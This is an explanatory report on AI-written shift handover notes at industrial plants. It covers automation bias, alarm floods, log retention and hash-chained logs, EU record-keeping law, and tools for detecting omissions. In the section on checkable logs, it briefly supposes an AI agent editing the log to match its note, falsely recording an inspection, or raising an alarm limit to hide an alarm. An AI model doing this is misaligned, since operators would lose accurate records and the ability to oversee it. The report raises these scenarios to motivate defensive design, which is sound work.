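People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong instruction, or to overlook a problem because the software did not mention it. The second error is the greater danger with a handover note.

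*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which was meant to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
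|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice and don't predict error rates in a clinic. The radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them, while an operator who wants to contradict a handover note first has to open another system and find the relevant entries.

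*Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

Automation bias is partly a sensible response to poor feedback. Suppose a note omits something important on one shift in 50, and one in ten of those omissions comes to light. An operator would then learn of a bad note about once in 500 shifts. With four crews sharing two shifts a day, each operator works about 180 shifts a year, so this would happen about once every three years. Meanwhile, every check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile.

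Operators can also lose the skill to check a note against the logs. People learn what a normal log looks like by reading ordinary logs, and summaries remove most of the reason to read them. One of the Volvo engineers noticed that a summary had described normal behaviour as a fault, and thought someone less experienced might have been misled. Several said new testers found the work hard to take over because most of the knowledge came from hands-on practice.

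*LLM-based Log Analysis*, a master's thesis by Hailu and Gupta (2026), studied a similar tool with 14 practitioners at the engineering company Bosch. The practitioners said it sped up investigations and reduced the need to read logs by hand. They especially valued it for complex and unfamiliar failures, presumably the ones where they were least able to tell whether it was right. The thesis highlights over-reliance and reduced critical reasoning as risks. These findings are perceptions, and the study did not measure whether the practitioners had become worse at reading logs.

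The operators at Grangemouth in the 1990s all read back through earlier logs after taking over a shift. If machine-written notes replace that habit, a plant may not notice the loss until the software fails or a note looks suspicious. A plant could preserve the skill of reading logs by having operators write some notes themselves, straight from the log, and compare them with the software's. No one seems to have tested how much practice that would take.

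### When the log is unreadable

The best argument for machine-written summaries is that people can't always read the raw record. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, escaped and caught fire at the BP-Husky Toledo refinery in Oregon, Ohio, killing two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024) gives the alarm counts.

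Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., one operator's desk at Toledo received 3,712 alarms, or one every 12 seconds on average. Engineers commonly call more than ten alarms in ten minutes an alarm flood, because an operator can't properly analyse and react to more than that. The desk received at least ten alarms in nearly every ten-minute period for almost 12 hours. After the night shift began, at about 4:50 p.m., it received between 24 and 281 every ten minutes.

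Liquid had begun to overflow into a drum that was meant to supply gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The drum's high-level alarm went off at 6:10 p.m., and a board operator radioed colleagues outside at 6:17. During those seven minutes the desk received 55 alarms. The system had colour-coded the drum's alarm as high priority, but the Safety Board concluded that the number of alarms had overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical alarms late and made errors as a result.

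The night crew had arrived in the middle of this. To catch up on the day, they would have had to go through some ten hours of alarms while new ones kept coming. Reading all 3,712 at five seconds each would take more than five hours. In January 2022, by contrast, the desk received an average of 4.85 alarms an hour, so a crew could have read a whole shift's alarms in about five minutes. The full alarm list is short enough for operators to check a note against it on an ordinary night, but too long on the nights when the note is most likely to leave something out.

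A summary that grouped the related alarms and listed the rising drum level first might have helped the crew at Toledo, though nobody has tested this. It would have had to be correct, because the crew had no time to check it. It would also have had to pick out one alarm among 55, which the colour code was already meant to do.

Reducing the number of alarms makes the record easier for people and software to read. The Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, told the Safety Board that it measures alarm floods daily and monthly. It also keeps a list of desks that exceed a set number of alarms in ten minutes, reviews each case and decides what to do about it. Monthly averages alone would not be enough. A widely used industry standard recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1 percent of the time. That allows roughly 7.2 hours a month, which could all fall in one shift.

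### What a checkable log needs

Operators can't check a note against records the plant has already deleted. Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days. If it stuck at even intervals and the plant kept its logs for 30 days, an operator looking back would find about four of those instances. It took five years of records to establish that crews at Texas City overfilled the tower in 15 of 19 startups. Plants may also thin out old data to save space. If they keep only hourly averages, the records won't show that a bearing briefly reached 85 °C.

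The operator must also be able to search the records. The same machine may be "P-101B" in the alarm list, "pump B" in the staff log and "cooling pump 2" on a work order. A search for one name would miss entries under the others, and the operator might take an empty result to mean that the pump had no problems. A plant can avoid this by giving each piece of equipment one identifier and using it in every system.

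When records come from several systems, differences between their clocks can put events in the wrong order. Suppose an operator closes a valve at 02:10:00 and the pressure rises, setting off an alarm 20 seconds later. If the alarm system's clock runs a minute slow, it will record the alarm at 02:09:20. Someone who combines the two records may conclude that the operator closed the valve in response to high pressure, when closing it caused the high pressure.

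Operators also need a way to read the log without the AI that wrote the note. If their only access is a chatbot that uses the same search and language model, it may well miss the same entries the note left out. Suppose the note omits 1 in 20 bypasses, and a plain list of bypasses also omits 1 in 20, for unrelated reasons. A given bypass would then be missing from both only 1 time in 400. If the note and the list depend on the same faulty filter, it could be missing from both 1 time in 20. A plain list also remains available when the AI is out of service.

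Finally, the program that writes the note must not be able to change the log. Otherwise, it could make the log match a mistaken or misleading note. The simplest protection is to give the program read-only access to the log. An AI agent that also runs equipment needs to record its actions, so it should be able to add entries but not alter or delete old ones.

In an append-only log, entries can be added but not changed or deleted. If an operator records the wrong valve, that entry stays and a later one corrects it. Readers can see both entries and when the correction was made.

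Engineers can make tampering visible by linking the entries together. For each entry the system computes a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, because even a tiny change in the text produces a different one. The hash of entry *i* depends on the entry itself, eᵢ, and on the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 1,000 in a log of 4,800 therefore changes its own hash and the 3,800 that follow. A program with full control of the log could recompute all of them in well under a second, so protection against fraud depends on storing a copy of the latest hash somewhere the program cannot reach. If the system sends a copy there every hour, any later change to an entry made before the last copy will produce a mismatch.

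An append-only log protects entries from later changes, but it does not ensure that they are true or that nothing is missing. If an agent falsely records that it inspected a pump, the log preserves that entry like any other. An agent could also keep an alarm out of the log by raising the alarm's limit, so the control system should record every change to the limits.

### Record-keeping law

The European Union's AI Act sets logging rules only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these rules have not yet taken effect. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires deployers, such as a plant that uses the system, to keep logs under their control for at least six months too, and to assign human oversight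 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, including some critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that installed a note-writing program in 2026 might therefore not have to meet the duties for years.

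The EU AI Act's rules on critical infrastructure might not apply to a note-writing program. They cover AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but don't mention refineries or chemical plants. Under the 2026 amendments, a system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or efficiency is not a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety is. The program's supplier could argue that it only assists the user, but a regulator could reply that a note that leaves out a bypassed switch puts people in danger.

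None of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a handover note, so they do not settle whether note-writing programs are high-risk. Software that manages trouble tickets for digital infrastructure and a program that warns a grid control room of a likely outage, as one safety measure among several, are both outside the high-risk category. A program that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, is high-risk, but in another example anomaly detection is not high-risk when an operator checks the results. Most note-writing programs look closer to the examples outside the category.

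Even where the Act applies, it would give limited help to someone checking a note. It covers the AI system's own logs, not the plant's alarm lists and sensor histories. Article 12 does not explicitly require a note-writing program to save the text it received, and without that text nobody can tell whether an omission happened before or during the writing. The article also has no rule against editing the logs. Six months of logs would have been enough to cover Buncefield's 102 days, but not a pattern like the one at Texas City.

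The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that reflect the Act's, including those on recording and keeping logs. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, which covers quality assurance, requires American nuclear plants to keep enough records to show that they have carried out work affecting quality. These records must include operating logs and the results of inspections and tests. People must be able to identify and retrieve them, and the company must set rules on how long it keeps them, where, and who is responsible. A plant that adopted machine-written handover notes would still have to keep the operating logs they were based on.

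## What makes a missing item easier to find?

A complete, searchable log lets an operator find what a note left out, but the operator still needs a reason to look. Researchers have tried four ways to give operators that reason. A logbook can require an entry under every heading, so that gaps are easy to see. Software can compare the machines' log with the outgoing worker's own account. It can also predict which facts an experienced writer would have included, or change a fact in the source record to see whether the note changes too. Only the logbook headings seem to have been tested with refinery operators.

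### An entry under every heading

If a logbook has a heading for bypassed protections and the writer must fill it in on every shift, even if only with "nothing to report", a blank means the writer skipped it. The incoming operator can then ask about it before the writer goes home.

Honeywell tested such a logbook on a realistic simulator of a distillation unit, with ten pairs of operators from Engen's oil refinery in Durban, South Africa. In each pair, one operator dealt with a power cut or a burst steam pipe, shut the unit down and handed over to the other, who had to restart it. Senior engineers played the field staff and supervisors by radio and phone.

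Each pair did this once with the refinery's usual electronic logbook, which had general headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment", and once with a logbook that had detailed sub-headings from a checklist. Experts at the refinery wrote a model log for each scenario, and the researchers counted how many of the model log's items each operator's log contained.

| Average result | Usual logbook | Checklist logbook |
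|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the log contained | 57.5% | 76.1% |
| Items the incoming operator recalled after the handover | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Questions answered correctly during the next shift | 48.6% | 56.4% |
| Length of the handover | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

Only the gain in the log was statistically significant. Honeywell describes the gains in recall and correct answers as trends, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.11. It labels these as one-sided, but they match two-sided tests of its published statistics. The one-sided values would be about 0.06, below the 0.10 threshold it had set. The checklist added 19 percentage points to the log but only 9 to what the incoming operator remembered, so about half of the improvement did not carry over to the operator's memory.

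Every pair used the checklist logbook second. Honeywell chose this order so that operators could not apply what they learned from the checklist to the usual logbook. It expected practice to make little difference, but any benefit from practice would have improved the checklist's results. The scenarios also included at least one event for every category on the checklist, so the results give little idea of what happens to an event that fits none of them.

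Later accounts overstate the result. Plocher, Laberge and Thompson (2012), in *A Critical Shift*, call it conclusive, although all three had worked on the original experiment, whose write-up described the analysis as exploratory. Wolters Kluwer's *How effective shift management prevents incidents* (2021) reports the nine-point gain in recalled items as 9 percent more operators who could describe the plant accurately, which the experiment did not measure.

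Engen later introduced a structured logbook at the refinery. Thompson and Plocher (2011), in *Structured Approach to Shift Handover Improves Situation Awareness*, report that the new logbook was much longer than the old one and that staff put too much under "Other". According to Plocher and colleagues, the software also lacked the checkboxes that incoming operators had used in the experiment to acknowledge each item. Engen considered adding a separate, shorter handover report. That would make the log easier to use, but somebody would again have to decide what to leave out.

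Evidence from a hospital trial gives some support for using a fixed structure. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department* describes a trial of one for handing over children brought in by rescue crews. Before the change, doctors remembered an average of 7.6 key items fifteen minutes after a handover. By the end of the trial, they remembered 8.9, and the nurses' average had risen from 7.3 to 8.3. These figures compare earlier and later periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

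Filling in a required entry can become a habit. Someone who writes "nothing to report" under the same heading every night may also write it on the night when a colleague has bypassed a switch. A language model can fill in every heading even more easily, whether or not it has checked anything.

### Comparing the log with the worker's account

Logs miss things that people notice, and people forget things that logs record. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Kayleigh Bishop and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder combine the two accounts in five steps:

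1. Fixed rules turn the log into simple facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1". A language model rewrites the worker's report in the same form.
2. The program matches names across the two accounts, and a language model works out whom a phrase such as "someone to the north" refers to. Each fact in the worker's report then counts as confirmed, new or in conflict with the log.
3. Where the accounts conflict, the program keeps both versions and flags them.
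4. The program removes outdated facts. If Lily needed a medicine and later received it, the need disappears.
5. A language model writes the handover report from the remaining facts, which the program has grouped by place and person.

In one study, thirteen students played a computer game loosely modelled on a hospital floor. Each spent ten minutes fetching medicines and carrying messages for five patients, with a memory puzzle as an interruption. They then had five minutes to write a report for whoever took over. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, where patients explained what they needed.

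To score a report, the researchers estimated how much searching it would save the next player, who needs to know where each patient is, what the patient needs and where to get it. A vague fact earns part of the value of an exact one. If a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrows this to two, it earns 1 − 2/5, or 60 percent. False statements add a cost because they send the player to the wrong place. The overall score is:

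combined cost = searching the report fails to save + 3 × cost of false statements

The researchers chose the weight of three by hand because they judged that a false lead in this game does about three times as much harm as a missing fact. The table gives the median combined penalty for the 13 games, so lower is better.

| Report | Written by GPT-4.1-mini | Written by GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
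| Student's own report, unchanged | 1,151 (no model used) | |
| Log and student's report, given straight to the model | 773 | 203 |
| Log and student's report after reconciliation, outstanding needs only | 370 | 233 |
| Log and student's report after reconciliation, all facts | 361 | Not tested |
| Log alone | 275 | Not tested |

With GPT-4.1-mini, reports from the log alone had the lowest median penalty, even though the log had no conversations. Adding the student's account reduced searching further but introduced wrong names and places that nothing in the log contradicted. The triple weight on false statements does not by itself explain this result. Judging by the medians for the reconciled reports on outstanding needs, about 233 of the 370 units came from missing information and 137 from false statements, or 46 units before tripling. Without the tripling, the total would be about 279,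 still slightly above the 275 for the log alone.

A plant should still listen to its operators, because its instruments can be wrong. The game's log was always right, but the level transmitter at Texas City was wrong for hours. The score also gave no credit for advice, which made up an average of 35 percent of the clauses in the students' reports. One student recommended dealing with one patient at a time, and another wrote that patients were usually off the main room. No log contained such advice, and the program mostly dropped it. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping it in the worker's own words, in a separate section marked as unverified.

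GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.6-terra, the simplest method, giving the model both accounts and asking for a report, did best, and its reports contained no more false statements than the reconciled ones. Better models may remove much of reconciliation's accuracy advantage. Reconciliation still produces a stored list of conflicts and sources that somebody can inspect, which a single request to a model does not.

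Nobody took over a game from any of these reports, so the figures for harm to a successor's play are estimates and may not match how a real successor would have done. Thirteen short games played by beginners are also very different from work at a refinery.

Removing outdated facts from handover notes would be risky in a plant. At Buncefield, "gauge freed" would have cancelled "gauge stuck" 14 times. It would be safer to keep a fault and its earlier occurrences in the notes until somebody has recorded finding and fixing the cause.

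Comparing the log with the outgoing operator's account may be more useful for finding omissions than reading the finished report. A program could show the operator which facts are in the log but missing from their account. Bishop and colleagues propose letting the worker correct such discrepancies before the report becomes final, but have not yet tested this.

### Links between the note and its sources

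A program that records where each statement in a note came from can link the statement to its log entry. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes an early version for AI summaries of longer notes. The summary and source appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a system that splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and colours each claim by how well the sources support it.

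Such links help a reader catch fabrications but not omissions, since an omitted bypass has no link to click.

Readers may not use source links much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates for the source links were below 25 percent on every chatbot, and the highest click rate was about 12 percent. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor sources. The study was small and used everyday questions, such as why leaves change colour. Operators with more at stake might check sources more often.

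In a study of eight people reported in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants often went back to keyword search when an answer had no source passages or inadequate ones. One complained that some passages looked more like search results than an explanation of the answer.

Links must also run from the source to the note to reveal omissions. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for AI answers to questions about scientific papers. The tool splits both the papers and the answer into claims, picks the paper claims relevant to the question, and looks for a match in the answer. Paper claims without a match appear on red cards under "Claims omitted from answer", and a bar shows the share of relevant claims that the answer covers.

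Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using PaperTrail and an ordinary tool with source links. They trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but there was no clear difference in how much of its text they changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this partly to time pressure and a crowded screen. PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to answer each question. An operator with ten minutes to take over a plant might likewise read a list of omissions and trust the handover note less, without doing anything differently.

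Another way to get such a list is to have software write two summaries and compare them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a display that puts two AI summaries of the same testimony side by side and highlights facts that appear in only one. This comparison won't show a fact that both summaries omit, and they are more likely to omit the same fact if the same model wrote them from the same filtered record.

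### Learning from past summaries

PaperTrail uses the reader's question to decide which claims are relevant, but a handover note has no question to go by. OmitEHR, software from Lin and colleagues at Stanford University, instead learns salience from summaries that doctors wrote in the past. Its list of possible omissions is:

O = Top_K(R) ∩ {s ∈ R : c(s, N) = 0}

R is the set of sentences in the patient's record, and N is the machine-written summary. Top_K(R) contains the K sentences that a doctor is most likely to include. The coverage score c(s, N) is 2 if the summary states the content of sentence s, 1 if it contains something related, and 0 otherwise. The list therefore contains sentences that a doctor would probably have wanted but the summary does not cover.

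A sentence needs only a score of 1 to stay off the list, even if the summary omits a number or time that the sentence contains. In a plant, "pump B ran warm" might count as covering "bearing alarm at 85 °C, 01:10", and the operator would never learn that the temperature and time were missing.

Lin and colleagues trained OmitEHR on hospital stays that averaged about 580 sentences of notes. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label whether the doctor's own summary of the stay covered each sentence, then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels. Labelling all 5,000 stays in the study cost $678. Checking a new summary costs between 3 and 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds, because a large language model checks only the 100 sentences that the small model ranks highest. Using a large model to rate the importance of every sentence costs about six times as much.

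The researchers compared the two approaches on 25 summaries. For each summary, each approach produced a list of the ten most likely omissions, and two doctors reviewed the lists without knowing which approach had produced them.

| Average per summary, out of ten | OmitEHR | Large model judging every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that at least one doctor confirmed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Omissions that both doctors confirmed | 2.8 | 0.7 |

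OmitEHR did clearly better, though both doctors rejected 44 percent of its candidates and disagreed about another 28 percent. They usually rejected a candidate because it was unimportant, not because the summary already covered it. The doctors also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate's context, which may have influenced them.

The review shows how many of the listed omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the software missed. To measure that, doctors would have to read every record in full. The number could be large, because OmitEHR checks only the 100 highest-ranked sentences. On average, these included only 52 percent of the sentences that GPT-5-mini judged the doctor's summary to have covered, directly or indirectly. Raising the limit to 400 sentences would increase the share to 92 percent, but it would cost more and produce more candidates to review.

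A more basic problem is that such a detector, if trained on a plant's old handover notes, would learn what operators used to write down, including what they tended to miss. A detector trained on Buncefield's end-of-shift forms would have learned to leave out a gauge that had stuck and been freed during the night. At Texas City, it might have learned to treat an overfilled tower as normal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries may not contain everything important.

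The detector is worst at flagging rare faults, especially those that operators often left out of past notes. Suppose a plant has 5,000 old notes and a certain relief valve sticks on one shift in 1,000. About five of the notes will cover shifts when the valve stuck. If operators left the valve out of four of them, the detector will learn to rank it low and will be unlikely to flag it when a new note omits it.

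Doctors also have the advantage of writing a hospital summary at the end of the stay, when they know how the illness developed, while an operator writes a handover note before anyone knows which small fault will become serious. A plant could correct for this by having experts rewrite old notes with hindsight and training the detector on those. It could also keep a fixed list of items, such as bypasses and skipped tests, that the software always checks, however the detector ranks them. Nobody seems to have tried either for handover notes.

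### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring how the change affects the likelihood of the summary, rather than by asking a model whether the fact is in the summary.

Suppose the log records that an operator slowed pump B to 80 percent, and someone changes this to 60 percent. If the note contains "pump B at 80 percent", a language model should assign the note a lower probability given the altered log than given the original. If the note does not mention the pump's speed, the change should make little difference to that probability, so a small difference suggests that the note omits the speed.

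For a note N made up of T tokens, n₁ to n_T, the average log-likelihood given a source record R is:

ℓ(N | R) = (1/T) × Σ log p(nₜ | R, n₁, …, nₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the record and the part of the note before it. If R′ is the altered record, the effect of the change is:

Δ = ℓ(N | R) − ℓ(N | R′)

The method averages Δ over up to three replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them. The note stays the same throughout, and the model that scores it can be different from the one that wrote it.

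The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in only one fact. One summary in each pair stated the fact, and in the other the researchers had removed it or made it vague. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one with it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

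With four small open models, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The best alternative, a program that checks whether a summary implies the fact, scored 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the changes so that they no longer matched the fact, a single change scored only about 0.54, so the method was responding to the right part of the source.

However, the method also responded to wording, as replacing a phrase with another of the same meaning often changed the likelihood too. Subtracting this effect lowered AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.62. At that level, the method ranks a pair correctly about six times in ten, which is too unreliable for deciding whether a note mentions a disabled safety switch.

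The kind of fact may also matter. With a single replacement, the method scored 0.89 on quantities but 0.72 on reasons for decisions, though these groups contained only 20 and 24 pairs. If the difference is real, the method is weaker on a kind of fact that handover notes are especially likely to leave out.

Someone also has to name the fact before the method can test it, and Karkehabadi and colleagues do not cover how to choose it. An operator who already suspects that a note omits a bypass can read the note to check, or ask a language model to. Some alternatives in the study did something similar and scored worse, but they used small models. A leading model of late 2026 might do much better.

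The method would need further work before it could handle a plant's records. It gave the model at most 3,500 characters of source text, and a log of 4,800 entries with 60 characters each would be about 82 times as long. The method also requires token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. Twelve of the 80 pairs were constructed incorrectly, though leaving them out barely changed the results.

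### What each remedy needs and misses

| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry under every heading | Headings that suit the plant | Events that fit no heading, and careless "nothing to report" entries | A longer log and, in Durban, 44 more seconds at handover |
| Comparing the log with the worker's account | Both accounts, and rules for matching facts and removing old ones | Events in neither account, and recurring faults that the rules treat as over | Writing the rules and settling conflicts |
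| OmitEHR | Thousands of past records with good summaries | Facts that past writers ignored, and any below the cut-off | Reading about ten sentences per note, of which roughly four are false alarms |
| COVERAGE-TRACE | A named fact, altered versions of it and a model that gives token probabilities | Every fact that nobody named | Choosing facts and writing the alterations |

For most plants, required headings are the sensible place to start. They work without a language model, and they modestly improved the logs of real refinery operators. Comparing the log with the operator's account is a promising second step because it uses records that a plant already has. Good evidence from one hospital supports OmitEHR, but a plant would first need suitable training notes and a way to turn sensor readings into sentences. COVERAGE-TRACE is still a research method.

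The methods could work together, since they tend to miss different things. A detector might list an event that fits none of the headings, while a heading could prompt an entry about a rare fault that the detector ranks low. But they may miss more of the same things than it seems if the people who chose the headings also wrote the notes used to train the detector. None of these methods replaces a check for false statements, such as FaithDetector's. The three software methods also depend on the log being complete and accurate.

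They also work only if the event is in the log or in somebody's account, and the failed alarm at Texas City was in neither. A heading such as "alarms that should have sounded" might have revealed the failure if it had made the night operator stop and think.

### Keeping the conversation

Talking to the outgoing operator can bring out facts that no record contains. The incoming operator can ask why a valve is shut or whether anything seemed odd during the night, which is a good reason to keep the face-to-face handovers that HSE recommends.

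The Durban operators talked to each other whichever logbook they used, so the experiment shows what a structured log adds to a conversation but gives no evidence that a log could replace one. Honeywell also cites a review of aircraft incidents by Parke and Kanki, who traced maintenance defects to information that crews had failed to pass on at shift handover. They concluded that meeting face to face is essential and works better with structured written material, partly because a fact missed in one may be picked up from the other. Combining the two is standard practice at American nuclear plants.

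Spoken handovers also have gaps, because a tired operator talking from memory after twelve hours will forget things. Plocher and colleagues found that in many handovers nobody looks at the logbook. They recommend that the incoming operator ask questions and summarise what they have heard, so that the outgoing operator can correct misunderstandings. Both operators need training and time to do this. At Engen, the official twelve-hour shift included no time for handover, so staff did it on their own time.

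A list of possible omissions would probably be most useful during the handover conversation. Reading ten log entries takes less than a minute, and the person who worked the night can often tell at once which ones matter. They could dismiss false alarms quickly, and the incoming operator would hear the reasons behind the real omissions. Nobody seems to have tested this in a control room. The two shifts would also have to overlap, and the plant would have to pay for the extra minutes.
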